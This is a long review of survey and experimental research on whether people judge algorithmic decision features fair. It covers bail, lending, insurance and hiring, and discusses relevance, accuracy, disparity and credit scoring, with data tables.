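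| Domain | Weights from the same domain | Weights from the other domains, tested here | Weights from here, tested on the other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 82.6% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Child protection | 82.7% | 80.5% | 78.7% |
| Hospital care | 78.8% | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Insurance | 80.5% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Loans | 87.6% | 86.4% | 80.2% |
| Unemployment aid | 77.7% | 77.4% | 82.4% |
| All six together | 82.0% | – | – |

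The cross-domain figures are averages over the five other domains. The first two columns of percentages are the most useful to compare because both concern verdicts in the same domain. Using weights from other domains lowers accuracy by about one percentage point on average. The largest drop is 2.2 points, in child protection. The last column isn't comparable with the first because it concerns verdicts in other domains. Weights from unemployment aid did better in other domains than in their own, but only because verdicts about unemployment aid were the hardest to predict.

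Albach also fitted a single formula to all six domains. It predicted 82.0 per cent of verdicts correctly, slightly more than the average of 81.6 per cent for the six separate formulas. Albach saw this as further evidence that each property matters about as much in one domain as in another. However, the single formula was fitted to roughly six times as much data, which makes its weights more precise and could make up for ignoring some real differences between domains.

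### How much better than guessing?

Many of these verdicts are easy to guess, so an accuracy of 80 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. Albach compared the formulas with a program that always gives the same answer, "fair" or "unfair", whichever is right more often. In the 2017 bail ratings, with neutral answers left out, always answering "fair" would be right 54 per cent of the time.

That is a low bar, because guessing the more common answer for each feature would have been right 74 per cent of the time in 2017. Albach's bail respondents were divided in much the same way, so that figure should roughly hold for them too. Guessing would then get 26 of every 100 verdicts wrong, while Albach's bail formula gets about 17 wrong. The property ratings therefore remove around a third of the errors, which is a real improvement but much smaller than the formula's 82.6 per cent accuracy suggests.

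When Albach applied the same analysis to the older answers, from 2017, the formula did better, predicting 90.9 per cent of them. The newer answers were probably noisier, and an anonymous reviewer suggested that the population of Mechanical Turk workers had changed between the surveys.

Guessing the more common answer for each feature works even better in lending. More than nine in ten respondents agreed about each of four features, and more than eight in ten agreed about gender. Even if people had split evenly over the other five, guessing would be right about 70 per cent of the time. They can't have split evenly over all five, since property value scored 0.39, so the true figure may be nearer 80. The lending formula's 87.6 per cent, the best result in any domain, is therefore high in large part because hardly anyone disputed several of the features. Unemployment aid had no such features,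 so the ten-point difference between the two domains is not good evidence that people reason more consistently about loans.

The success of the cross-domain test also depends largely on one property, relevance, the only one with a consistently significant weight across the domains. Whether a feature causes the outcome had a significant weight only in bail and hospital care, and the other six properties had no significant weight in any domain. A formula that used relevance alone often predicted verdicts as well as one that used all eight properties. This suggests that people mostly apply the same rule to bail and lending, that relevant features are fair. The cross-domain accuracies would barely change even if people cared far more about privacy in insurance than in bail.

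Some respondents may have treated "relevant" as another word for "fair", a possibility Albach also raised. They would then have given the same answer twice, and a formula fitted in one domain would predict their fairness judgments in every other, no matter how they reasoned.

### One rule, different verdicts

A revised version of *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* summarizes Albach and Wright's work as finding that people's judgments are "predominantly consistent across the six decision-making domains". That is a fair description of the weights, but not of the verdicts, as credit history and health conditions show. People can apply the same rule and reach different verdicts if they assess a feature differently in each domain.

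Respondents' agreement about education varied across the four domains in which Albach included it. Agreement on its fairness was between 0.27 and 0.29 in bail, insurance and unemployment aid, but 0.13 in lending. Agreement on whether a person's education can cause the outcome was 0.39 in unemployment aid and 0.06 in insurance. Agreement on its relevance was almost 0.3 in bail and unemployment aid, and about 0.12 in insurance and lending.

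Imagine a respondent who thinks that schooling has a lot to do with finding work, something to do with repaying a loan and very little to do with whether a defendant will reoffend. She rates the relevance of education 6 for unemployment aid, 4 for loans and 2 for bail, and gives the other seven properties the same ratings each time. Suppose she is as likely as not to call education fair in lending. If relevance has the same weight for her everywhere as it had in the 2017 bail survey, where two extra points multiplied the odds of a "fair" verdict by 6.1, the results are:

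| Decision | Relevance of education | Odds of calling it fair | Chance of calling it fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 2 | 1 to 6.1 | 14% |
| Loans | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Unemployment aid | 6 | 6.1 to 1 | 86% |

She will probably call education unfair in bail and fair in unemployment aid, although her rule never changes.

Nobody in Albach's data matches this invented respondent, because each worker judged only one domain. Workers were randomly assigned to domains, so the groups should be similar on average, and it is reasonable to compare them. But similar average weights in two groups do not prove that any one person uses the same weights for bail and for loans.

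Researchers have also compared domains with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose which of several imaginary people should receive or lose a service. From many such choices, the researchers estimate how much each attribute counts. For example, if respondents strongly favoured parents when allocating housing but not when allocating medical treatment, having children would count heavily for housing and not at all for medical treatment. In one such experiment, with a large and mostly American sample of Mechanical Turk workers, the service at stake changed which attributes counted.

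This result and Albach's can both hold because the two methods measure different things. The weight of an attribute in a conjoint experiment reflects both what people believe about the attribute and how much those beliefs matter to them. Albach measured the beliefs separately, as property ratings, and then estimated how much they matter. The imaginary respondent above might well give education a large weight when choosing who gets unemployment aid and almost none when choosing who gets bail, and Albach's regression would still yield the same rule in both domains.

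So both results can be right. But the conjoint result would look the same if people had different values in each domain, for example if they thought housing should go to those who need it most and bail to those who deserve it. Choices alone can't distinguish these explanations. Choosing between people also differs from approving an algorithm's use of a feature. A person might give the last available flat to a family with children and still object to a housing office entering everyone's family status into a computer program.

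## Is a feature fair when it makes decisions more accurate?

In most of the six domains, people's ratings of a feature's relevance predicted their fairness judgments better than their ratings of the other seven properties combined. Albach found the same pattern in the 2017 bail answers. Many of the other properties, used alone, predicted these judgments hardly better than always guessing the same answer.

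This seems to conflict with Albach's pilot survey, in which at least 30 per cent of respondents in every domain used each property to explain their judgements. But respondents could choose several reasons. If everyone who calls a feature private also calls it irrelevant, privacy may be a real part of their reasoning, yet their privacy ratings would add nothing to a prediction that already uses their relevance ratings.

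Estornell and colleagues found a similar result when they asked 50 Mechanical Turk workers about features that an algorithm might use to hire people to label photographs, including eyesight, arrest record and parents' income. Each extra point of relevance, on a five-point scale, went with about 0.9 extra points of fairness, while a person's control over the feature made no measurable difference. This nearly one-for-one relationship is a little suspicious, because it could also arise if many respondents treated the questions about relevance and fairness as the same question.

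### What did people mean by "relevant"?

Respondents in the loan group rated how strongly they agreed that information about an applicant's income "is relevant to" loan decisions. Albach noted that they might have meant that knowing income helps a bank be right about more applicants, or they might have used "relevant" as another word for "fair". Albach would have learned something important about how people judge algorithms only if they meant accuracy, and very little otherwise.

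Albach ran two more surveys on the same six domains to find out. In one, 585 people rated "increases accuracy" instead of relevance, by saying how much they agreed that using a feature "would increase the accuracy of" bail decisions, loan decisions and so on. If the earlier respondents had taken "relevant" to mean "improves accuracy", the new ratings should show the same pattern as the old ones. If they had taken it to mean "fair", the predictions should get worse, because the new statement is much harder to mistake for one about fairness.

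The formula with all eight properties did worse than before in every domain except hospital care, so Albach thought that some of the original respondents may have used the two words as synonyms. But accuracy ratings alone still predicted verdicts well, in most cases better than any combination of the other properties, and Albach concluded that most people had meant accuracy.

In the other survey, 592 people rated only the seven remaining properties. Albach wanted to rule out a possibility raised by the synonym reading, that people who had already expressed their verdict under "relevance" had rated the other properties half-heartedly. If so, dropping relevance should have made the other seven ratings more informative. But compared with the original ratings of the same seven properties, predictions improved in only two domains, child protection and unemployment aid, and by less than 0.01 per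 cent.

When the survey left out relevance, the weight on whether a feature causes the outcome rose in every domain, and the weight on reliability rose in all but insurance. Albach thought relevance might have distracted people somewhat from these properties. Another explanation is that people who call a feature relevant often also think it causes the outcome, so a formula without relevance ratings will put more weight on causation as a substitute, even if nobody answers differently.

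The poorer predictions after the change of wording also have more than one possible explanation. For the first survey, Albach recruited "master workers", whom Mechanical Turk selects for their long record of approved work. The two later surveys accepted anyone with 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95 per cent. A check on a small batch found no significant difference between the two kinds of worker, but slightly more careless answers could lower the score however people understood the wording. The new question may also have lowered the score by being harder to answer. Most people have an opinion on whether a defendant's neighbourhood is relevant to bail, but far fewer can have any idea whether using it would increase the share of correct decisions.

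The main pattern had two exceptions. When Albach left out white respondents, causing the outcome replaced accuracy as the best single predictor in hospital care. When Albach left out men, accuracy ratings could no longer substitute for relevance ratings in insurance. These exclusions left only about 30 or 40 people per domain in each of the later surveys, so either exception could be due to who happened to take part.

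### Why a good prediction doesn't show a cause

Even if the new wording led all 585 people to answer only about accuracy, their answers couldn't show that beliefs about accuracy cause judgments about fairness.

As with the bail ratings, a person may first decide that a feature is unfair and then rate it poorly on every other question. Someone who distrusts banks might rate every feature poorly on every question.

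People's answers about accuracy can predict their fairness verdicts well even if beliefs about accuracy have no effect on those verdicts. Suppose 100 people judge whether a feature is fair by gut feeling, and 90 of them then give an answer about accuracy that matches their verdict. A formula based on the accuracy answers would get 90 per cent of the verdicts right, a higher share than any of Albach's six formulas. But convincing all 100 people that the feature improves accuracy would not change their verdicts.

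Albach's thesis suggests that a system's accuracy could itself serve as a measure of process fairness, and that removing unpopular features might make a system seem less fair because it would make more mistakes. Both ideas hold only if accuracy affects people's judgments of fairness, and testing that requires an experiment.

### Ratings before and after

In 2016, three years before Albach's first survey, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues came close to such an experiment. They asked 100 American Mechanical Turk workers about nine features from the Broward County records that ProPublica had published. For each feature, the workers were asked whether it is fair to use the information to estimate an offender's risk of reoffending, whether it is fair if it makes the estimate more accurate, and whether it is fair if it makes Black people more likely than white people to get a high-risk assessment. The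 table shows the percentage who answered "fair" to each question, with the change from the first question in brackets.

| Feature | No information | If more accurate | If Black people more often rated high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95 | 93 (−2) | 83 (−12) |
| Description of the charge | 86 | 92 (+6) | 71 (−15) |
| Degree of the charge | 85 | 91 (+6) | 69 (−16) |
| Juvenile felonies | 74 | 80 (+6) | 61 (−13) |
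| Juvenile misdemeanours | 65 | 71 (+6) | 53 (−12) |
| Other juvenile offences | 63 | 69 (+6) | 52 (−11) |
| Age | 44 | 61 (+17) | 32 (−12) |
| Gender | 26 | 55 (+29) | 24 (−2) |
| Race | 21 | 42 (+21) | 17 (−4) |

Approval of the three least popular features was much higher when they made decisions more accurate. Approval of using race doubled, and approval of using gender rose from a quarter of respondents to just over half. For the five features in the middle of the criminal-record group, from the description of the charge to other juvenile offences, approval rose by six points each. Approval of using prior offences fell by two points, or two people in the sample of 100.

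These rises depend partly on what people had assumed beforehand, so they are an imprecise measure of how much people care about accuracy. Nearly everyone expects a long record to predict further offences, so in answering the second question they suppose something they already believe, whereas someone who had assumed that race has no predictive value has to suppose something new. At first, 37 people objected to counting minor juvenile offences, and that number fell by only six when people were asked to suppose that counting them would improve the estimate. Perhaps those who still objected already believed that a troubled childhood predicts trouble later, but thought it wrong to hold it against an adult.

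By contrast, fewer people considered a feature fair if it increased disparity. Support for most features fell by between 11 and 16 points, but by only two for gender and four for race. Those two had fewer supporters to begin with, and many respondents had probably already assumed that using race would count against Black defendants. Six features still had majority support, although majorities of 52 and 53 per cent are too close to half to mean much in a sample this size. The researchers did not ask about a feature that both improves accuracy and increases disparity, which is the hard case for anyone designing such a system.

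The same people answered all three questions in a row, and they could easily guess that a researcher who adds "if it makes the estimation more accurate" expects the answer to change, so some of the change may be politeness. A few people did the opposite and called a feature fair only if it did not improve accuracy. They made up less than 5 per cent of respondents on any question, and the researchers kept them in the sample.

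In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018) repeated the exercise with 200 workers. They also collected 200 answers per feature on a second data set, about New Yorkers whom the police had stopped and questioned, where the task was to predict from 30 features whether a person was carrying an illegal weapon. In both sets of ratings, as in 2016, accuracy raised approval, disparity lowered it by more, and the ranking of the features stayed much the same.

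The question about disparity now concerned members of one group "falsely" getting a high-risk prediction, whereas the 2016 wording left open whether the higher assessments were correct. The researchers also discarded the judgments of people who turned against a feature because it was accurate, or in favour of one because it increased disparity. This exclusion builds part of the result into the data, but only a small part, because it affected fewer than 5 per cent of users. The doubling for race in 2016 came from a survey without this filter.

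In the police data, respondents thought it fair to consider whether someone "fits a relevant description", even though nobody chooses their height or face. Yet they put height, build and weight near the bottom of the list. A man's height is usually uninformative, but it matters if a witness has just described a very tall robber. People seem to want to see how a feature bears on the case, and being told that it improves accuracy doesn't show them that.

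### Accuracy without an obvious connection

Estornell and colleagues built their main experiment, published in 2024, around this difference. They presented participants with three algorithms for hiring people to label pictures of dogs by breed. The algorithms did not exist, and the researchers picked the workers at random, but the participants learned this only afterwards. The researchers also made up the accuracy figures, showing some participants a small gap between the algorithms and others a large one.

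| Algorithm | Features | Accuracy, small gap | Accuracy, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performance at labelling images | 88.4% | 73.0% |
| 2 | The same, plus eyesight and age | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| 3 | The same, plus parents' occupation and income | 94.7% | 94.7% |

Workers can't control their eyesight or age, but both are clearly related to looking at pictures. People in the pilot had called parents' income one of the least relevant features, and the accuracy figure is the only sign that it helps.

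The researchers asked 114 participants to compare two of the algorithms and recommend one. They overwhelmingly recommended the more accurate one, even when it used parents' income, and generally called it fairer too. These results fit the accuracy explanation, but the more accurate algorithm always had more information about each worker, so participants may have been responding to the extra information instead. They also judged fairness after making their recommendation, so they may have been defending their choice.

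Another 1,404 participants were the workers. Those who were rejected for the job clearly preferred algorithms 2 and 3 to algorithm 1 if they had seen the accuracy figures, and had no significant preference if they hadn't. This is better evidence, because the figures themselves seem to have made the difference. At the end, each worker could share part of a one-dollar bonus with the person who had supposedly chosen the algorithm. Among rejected workers who had seen no figures, fewer shared when the algorithm used parents' occupation and income, and more shared when it added only eyesight and age. Estornell and colleagues concluded that the people who choose an algorithm take higher accuracy as proof that its features are relevant, while the people it judges want a connection they can understand.

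### Accuracy or harm?

American constitutional lawyers have long disagreed about what is wrong with discrimination. Some say the government may not sort people by race at all. Others say it may not make disadvantaged groups worse off, and that considering race can be acceptable if it helps them. Nyarko and colleagues ran their July 2020 experiment to find out which of these ideas explains the public's preference for risk tools that ignore race and sex.

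Half of the 1,009 respondents considered race and half considered sex. Across both groups, 126 people received no information, 120 read the passage about how a blind tool can hurt Black defendants or women, and 613 saw release figures from a hypothetical study. Most of the rest saw real figures from Broward County. All respondents then chose between the two tools, and the researchers scored a slight preference as −1 or 1 and a strong one as −3 or 3.

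Without information, 76 per cent strongly preferred the race-blind tool and 14 per cent slightly preferred it, for an average of about −2.2. Reading a two-paragraph passage raised the average to close to 0. The increase for sex was smaller and only just statistically significant (p = 0.048).

But the passage describes a blind tool as both getting the risk wrong and producing racial inequality. A reader might respond to the argument about accuracy or to the one about harm to a group.

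When people who preferred the race-specific tool explained their choice in their own words, many said that it would make better predictions. Only two clearly said that they chose it because more Black defendants would go free. Nyarko and colleagues suspected that respondents were reluctant to give this reason, since other research has found that people think less of those who justify a rule by its consequences. That may be right, but if respondents meant what they wrote, they changed their minds because they thought the tool would be more accurate.

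The hypothetical figures partly separate the two arguments, because they show only who goes free. The blind tool always released half of each group. The race-specific tool released 30, 45, 50, 55 or 70 of every 100 Black defendants, depending on the version a respondent saw, and the more Black defendants it released, the fewer white defendants it released. Support rose with the number of Black defendants released, so people care about the effect on the group even when they know nothing about accuracy.

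Support stayed lower after people saw the figures than after they read the passage, and the researchers guessed that this was because the passage was easier to relate to. Another reason may be that the two tasks describe different changes. In the passage, considering race corrects an error. In the figures, the blind tool releases both groups equally, while the most generous race-specific tool releases 70 Black and 30 white defendants, with no reason given for the 40-point gap. Someone who wants accurate and equal treatment could approve of the correction and dislike the gap. But the passage also included an appeal to experts and a claim that the blind tool discriminates, so we can't be confident that accuracy explains the extra support.

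Nyarko and colleagues also had everyone choose between two reasons for leaving race or sex out: that it is wrong to judge people by what others in their group have done, or that including it would put more Black defendants or women in jail. Only 25 per cent of those without information, and 32 per cent of everyone else, chose the reason about jail. As expected, people who chose that reason responded more strongly to the passage. Those who chose the principle also became more willing to use race after reading it, so the principle was not absolute for at least some of them. The comparison is rough, because probably only about 20 readers of each passage chose the reason about jail.

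As a check on the method, some respondents learned that the Broward figures came from a real study and others that they were hypothetical. The average answers were −1 and −0.86 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring about the 2016 survey, which also asked people to suppose something without offering proof.

### How much does accuracy explain?

The 2016 ratings allow a rough estimate of how much beliefs about accuracy explain these judgements. In the second column of that table, respondents suppose that each feature makes the algorithm's estimate more accurate. If people called some features fairer than others only because they think some help and others don't, the percentages in that column should be about equal. Instead, they range from 42 for race to 93 for prior offences, compared with 21 to 95 when respondents had no information. Supposing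 that every feature helps therefore shrinks the gap between the most and least popular features from 74 points to 51, or by about a third.

That third could be too low, because respondents weren't told how much more accurate the estimate would become and may have imagined a big gain from prior offences and a tiny one from race. It could also be too high, if some respondents changed their answers because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Still, either effect would have to be large to bring the figure close to zero or 100%. Beliefs about accuracy very likely cause some of the verdicts, but most of the difference between prior offences and race seems to have other causes.

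Albach's result is easy to overstate. Relevance ratings predict fairness verdicts well partly because they reflect more than accuracy, including whatever makes people feel that a piece of information does not belong in the decision. In 2016, 58 per cent of respondents thought it unfair to use race even if it improved the estimate. A regression on Albach's ratings could not have shown how firmly they would hold that view.

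Accuracy might matter more as a minimum requirement. People may reject a feature they believe is useless, but still need reasons beyond accuracy to accept one that works. Albach's ratings fit this idea, but these experiments only gave people reasons to think better of a feature. Nobody asked people whether a popular feature, such as the seriousness of the current charge, would still be fair to use if it turned out to predict nothing.

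## Which data may a lender or an insurer use?

Lenders and insurers usually defend the data they use by saying that the data are predictive. In 2008, when newspapers criticised American Express for setting credit limits partly by where customers shopped, a spokesperson replied that "it's purely math". The head of a company that bases loans on unconventional data said that "all data is credit data". *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (Kiviat 2021) quotes both remarks and reports a survey of how far the American public accepts this defence.

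The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,095 US adults for Kiviat from 11 to 14 February 2019, and she weighted the answers to match the adult population. Each person considered a car insurer and a lender, in random order. The insurer wanted to predict who would file a claim, and the lender who would fail to repay on time. Both would charge risky customers more or turn them away. Respondents read that each company "has done statistical analysis and says each type of information helps predict" the outcome. They then rated how fair it was for the insurer to use each of 16 types of data, and did the same for 16 types used by the lender. The scale ran from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair), with 3 meaning neither fair nor unfair.

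### Sixteen types of data, twice

Kiviat's supplement lists the average ratings, which have a standard error of about 0.04.

| Car insurance | Mean | Lending | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident history | 4.07 | Paying rent on time | 3.97 |
| Speeding tickets | 3.98 | Credit report or score | 3.82 |
| Hard braking and sharp turns | 3.20 | Paying utility bills on time | 3.78 |
| Credit report or score | 2.76 | Income | 3.58 |
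| Time of day or night when driving | 2.63 | Paying the TV bill on time | 3.55 |
| Zip code | 2.58 | Paying for childcare on time | 3.54 |
| Where the person drives | 2.58 | Number of addresses in five years | 2.89 |
| Number of addresses in five years | 2.45 | Speeding tickets | 2.75 |
| Income | 2.37 | Zip code | 2.37 |
| Renting or owning a home | 2.24 | Smoking | 2.33 |
| Education | 2.20 | College major | 2.12 |
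| Sex | 2.03 | Social media use | 1.99 |
| Social media use | 1.80 | Grocery purchases | 1.97 |
| Race or ethnicity | 1.77 | Sex | 1.94 |
| Websites visited | 1.74 | Websites visited | 1.92 |
| Grocery purchases | 1.70 | Race or ethnicity | 1.86 |

Respondents had just read that everything on the list helps predict claims or missed payments. Even so, only three of the insurer's 16 items and six of the lender's scored above the midpoint for fairness. Around three quarters of respondents thought it fair for insurers to use accident history and for lenders to use rent payments. About as many thought it unfair for insurers to use grocery purchases and for lenders to use race.

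People disagreed about the items in the middle of each list. In lending, 36 per cent thought it fair to use an applicant's number of addresses and 37 per cent thought it unfair. Half of respondents thought it fair for an insurer to record hard braking and sharp turns, with 20 per cent calling it very fair and 19 per cent very unfair.

### The same speeding ticket

Ten types of data appear in both the lender's and the insurer's lists, and the ratings of three differed sharply between the two. Seventy-five per cent of respondents considered speeding tickets fair for a car insurer to use, but only 33 per cent considered them fair for a lender. For credit scores, the share was 36 per cent for the insurer and 68 per cent for the lender. Income also rated more than a point higher on the scale for the lender. Albach's consensus scores had shown that people agree about the use of credit history in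 lending but disagree about it in insurance. Kiviat's percentages also show which side the majority takes.

The same people rated both industries, so differences between samples can't explain these shifts. A general preference for one industry can't explain them either, because approval of using credit scores and income was higher for lenders than for insurers, while approval of using speeding tickets was less than half as high.

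The shifts also limit what control can explain. A driver has the same control over her speeding whether an insurer or a lender looks at her tickets, and the tickets are equally private in both cases, but their relevance to the decision differs. Relevance seems to matter much less for the items at the bottom of the lists. Ratings of race, sex, browsing history and social media differed by less than 0.2 points between the industries, and ratings of groceries by less than 0.3.

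### What people wrote

Kiviat asked respondents to explain some of their ratings. Everyone explained their ratings of the number of addresses, for both companies, and one other rating about credit scores, driving data or household bills.

People who called data fair mostly wrote that it was related to the outcome. A few relied on the statistics Kiviat had mentioned. One wrote that if moving house correlates with accidents, it "seems like a fair thing to consider". Far more people worked out a connection for themselves, in one of two ways.

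Some respondents reasoned from similar situations, arguing that a person who pays the TV bill late will probably pay a loan late, since both are bills. Others reasoned from conduct to character. One wrote that people who are responsible with credit are "more likely to be a responsible driver", and another that someone who seldom moves is stable and will therefore repay. Reasoning from character applies to much more data, because almost anything a person does can count as a sign of recklessness or reliability. It also involves blame, which makes a higher price look deserved.

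People who called data unfair sometimes denied that it was related to the outcome being predicted. One objected that a foreclosure has no effect on how safely a person drives. But the most common complaint was that the data group together people who differ morally. Some people move because of an eviction and others because of a better job, a sick parent or a military transfer. One respondent said that someone driving late at night "might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer". Many of these complaints were about things people can't control, such as medical bills that ruin a credit score, an ex-husband who delays the childcare payment, or a freezing winter that makes the heating bill unaffordable.

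An invented example shows why accurate prediction doesn't resolve this complaint. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have moved house often. Of these, 900 moved for work or family, and 45 of them (5 per cent) will default. The other 100 moved to escape their debts, and 40 of them (40 per cent) will default. The default rate for the whole group is therefore 8.5 per cent, compared with, say, 5 per cent among people who stayed put. A lender that charges all 1,000 for a risk of 8.5 per cent has calibrated scores, because the predicted rate matches the group's actual rate. But the 900 who moved for work or family are charged for more than their own 5 per cent risk, only because the lender groups them with the 100 who moved to escape their debts.

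Kiviat concludes that Americans object to grouping people only when the wrong people are grouped together. That is probably close to the truth, but accident history was the most accepted item in car insurance even though it also mixes people who differ morally. Kiviat's wording did not separate accidents by fault, so the category included both the drunk driver and the person he hits. People seem to tolerate a mixed category when it is obviously connected to the outcome, and start to think of the innocent exceptions when the connection is weaker.

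A lender would also find the complaint awkward to satisfy. To distinguish people who moved to look for work from those fleeing their creditors, it would have to ask why each applicant moved, and many people would presumably dislike that question more than the original one.

These explanations are good evidence of how people argue but somewhat weaker evidence of how they reach their ratings, because people wrote them after rating. Kiviat sorted the answers herself and says which reasons were common but not how many people gave each. More importantly, she asked nobody to explain a rating of race, sex, groceries, browsing or social media. Her two main reasons therefore come from answers about data in the middle and upper parts of the lists, and she has to infer why people reject the data at the bottom. Privacy came up less often than those two reasons, but people might have mentioned it often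 if she had asked why an insurer shouldn't read a customer's browsing history.

### What is left of "it's purely math"

Telling people that data are predictive is not enough to make them call the data fair. Average ratings in car insurance ran from 1.70 to 4.07 on a scale only four points wide, even though every item was described as predictive.

Respondents may not have believed the statement that the data help. Kiviat wrote only that the company "says" they do, and some respondents denied any correlation. She also didn't say how much each type of data helps. Everyone read the statement, so there is no comparison group to show how much it changed the answers, but Kiviat thinks it probably pushed them towards "fair". That fits the 2016 ratings of features for predicting reoffending, where approval of most features rose when people supposed that the feature improved accuracy.

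But disbelief does not fully explain the objections. One respondent accepted that counting a person's moves "may statistically work for the lender" and still called it "grossly unfair" to the individual. Another wrote much the same about late childcare payments. Both thought that a pattern in a group was a poor reason to charge a particular person more.

Legislators and regulators had reacted similarly. In *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), Kiviat studied the American policy debate over credit scores in car insurance. Policymakers wanted to know why the scores predict claims, and whether a bad score meant irresponsibility or bad luck. When the mathematical argument did not satisfy them, the industry began to say that credit scores are a sign of personal responsibility. Many of Kiviat's respondents later reasoned from character in the same way, without prompting.

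### Credit scores in car insurance

American drivers with poor credit pay on average twice as much for car insurance as those with excellent credit and the same driving record, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2023), an advocacy group. Michigan Public (2025) quoted an insurance agent in Oregon, many of whose clients are recent immigrants from Venezuela with little US credit history. She said she often has to offer them rates of $500 to $700 a month to insure an old, cheap car, and that some go without insurance.

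Public opinion on using credit scores to price car insurance seems to vary with who asks. In Britain, the consumer group Fairer Finance reported in *Insurance industry's data-driven pricing model faces public backlash* (July 2025) that 54 per cent of consumers think it unfair to charge people more for car insurance because of a low credit score. A larger share, 72 per cent, thought it unfair to use the customer's email address. But 77 per cent called it fair to use driving experience, and 85 per cent called it fair to use accidents that were the driver's own fault.

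Surveys by the American insurance industry's own research body, the Insurance Research Council, are more favourable to insurers. *Public Perceptions Regarding the Fairness of Insurance Rating Factors* reports that consumers think most pricing factors are fair, including 11 of the 14 car insurance factors in the survey. Carrier Management (2023), a trade magazine, named the three that fewer than half considered fair: education (45 per cent), gender (42) and marital status (41). In another council survey, with more than 7,000 respondents, most consumers agreed with using credit-based scores to price insurance, "especially for drivers with good credit who could benefit", according to the summary in InsuranceNewsNet's *U.S. Consumers Understand Importance of Maintaining Good Credit*.

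The wording of the questions may explain a good part of the disagreement. Suppose an insurer charges $800 to drivers with good credit and $1,200 to drivers with poor credit. It can call the $400 difference a discount for good credit or a surcharge for poor credit without changing either price. A person who hears about the discount thinks of a careful customer getting a reward. Kiviat's respondents heard only that risky customers would pay more or get no policy, and the British question was also about paying more. None of these surveys tested both wordings on comparable groups, so this explanation is still a guess.

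Sponsorship may also affect the results, since insurers and consumer groups each commissioned surveys that suited them. Kiviat had a public research grant, according to her acknowledgements, but one of her advisers on the questionnaire was Douglas Heller, who directs insurance policy at the Consumer Federation of America.

The industry's findings match Kiviat's on one point. The council's respondents saw a link between people's credit history and whether they will pay future bills, but were less confident of a link to insurance claims. We would expect this difference if people approve of credit scores when they can see how the scores relate to the decision.

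### Dutch insurance, from house numbers to step counters

In 2015 the Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond found that drivers at numbers 11A and 11B could pay different prices for car insurance. In 2022 it still found price differences within the same street. *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence* (van Bekkum, 2026) describes one customer who paid up to €200 a year more than a neighbour of the same age and gender with the same car.

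*Discrimination and AI in insurance* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues, 2025) reports a Dutch survey that used house numbers as one of its examples. The paper distinguishes two trends. In data-intensive underwriting, an insurer searches more and more data for anything that correlates with claims and bases its prices on what it finds. In behaviour-based insurance, an insurer monitors what a customer does, for example with a device in the car, and adjusts the price accordingly.

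The researchers recruited 999 adults through a commercial panel. Recruitment probably took place in the first half of 2025, based on the study's ethics reference number. The sample was varied but not fully representative. Only 18 per cent had a low level of education, compared with 26 per cent of the Dutch population. Respondents took about eight minutes and earned €0.75.

For each practice, people rated from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree) how far they agreed that it is fair, that the policyholder can influence the premium this way, and that it is "logical that the insurer determines the premium like this". They first read that the insurer predicts claims from information about the customer, but unlike Kiviat's participants, they weren't assured that each piece of information helps with the prediction.

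| The insurer sets the premium by | Fairness | Influence | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving behaviour, from a tracker in the car | 3.30 | 3.69 | 3.22 |
| Price of the car | 3.17 | 3.29 | 3.27 |
| Age | 2.76 | 2.35 | 2.98 |
| Top speed of the car | 2.30 | 2.61 | 2.29 |
| Living in a poor neighbourhood (life insurance) | 2.19 | 2.14 | 2.46 |
| Size of the town | 2.15 | 2.22 | 2.28 |
| Postal code | 2.14 | 2.16 | 2.26 |
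| More than 10,000 steps a day (life insurance) | 2.07 | 2.81 | 2.06 |
| Gender | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| Colour of the car | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.53 |
| Letter in the house number | 1.55 | 1.76 | 1.49 |
| Odd or even house number | 1.45 | 1.66 | 1.37 |

Only tracked driving and the price of the car scored above the midpoint for fairness. (The paper's text lists the car's top speed instead of its price, but the tables show this is a mistake.) Asking whether a practice was "acceptable" instead of "fair" gave nearly the same scores.

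### Who pays more, and who may buy

Some questions mentioned consequences for the poor. In one, a life insurer charges more in poorer neighbourhoods because poorer Dutch people live on average seven years less than richer ones and so pay premiums for a shorter time. This practice received a fairness score of 2.19, which fell to 1.99 when the researchers added that people with a migration background would pay more on average as a result. In another, an insurer charges more for burglary insurance where there are more burglaries, which "leads to poorer people paying higher premiums on average". This practice scored 1.78.

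Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues conclude that people find it unfair when the poor pay more. The scores fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because nobody rated the burglary premium without the sentence about poorer people. Using postal codes in car insurance scored only 2.14, even though that question didn't mention poverty. Oddly, the burglary insurer, which raises prices for the poor only as a side effect, scored lower than the life insurer, which does so deliberately. Respondents also found the burglary premium less logical (2.01 against 2.46), even though burglaries are what the policy covers. Perhaps they thought of the neighbours of burglars, or of burglary victims who lose their belongings and then pay a higher premium.

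The practice that respondents rejected most clearly was offering insurance policies only to some groups. In the Netherlands, one company markets insurance for the highly educated on the grounds that they file fewer claims, and another sells car insurance for doctors. Respondents judged policies each reserved for one of eleven groups, and the fairness scores ranged only from 1.78 (for estate agents) to 1.88 (for the unemployed). Lawyers scored 1.80, hairdressers 1.81 and family doctors 1.85.

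A policy for the unemployed scored similarly to one for lawyers, so people apparently object to the exclusion itself rather than to privileges for the well-off. The scores might also be similar because some respondents picked one answer and repeated it across the eleven nearly identical questions. The researchers removed people who finished in under four minutes or failed both attention checks, but that would not catch everyone who did this.

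### Being watched at the wheel

Behaviour-based insurance should appeal to those who think people should be held responsible for their own choices. A driver can lower her premium by braking more gently, but she can't change her age. Some insurance scholars call behaviour-based pricing fairer than traditional pricing for this reason, and the Dutch researchers saw some preliminary support for this view in the score for tracked driving.

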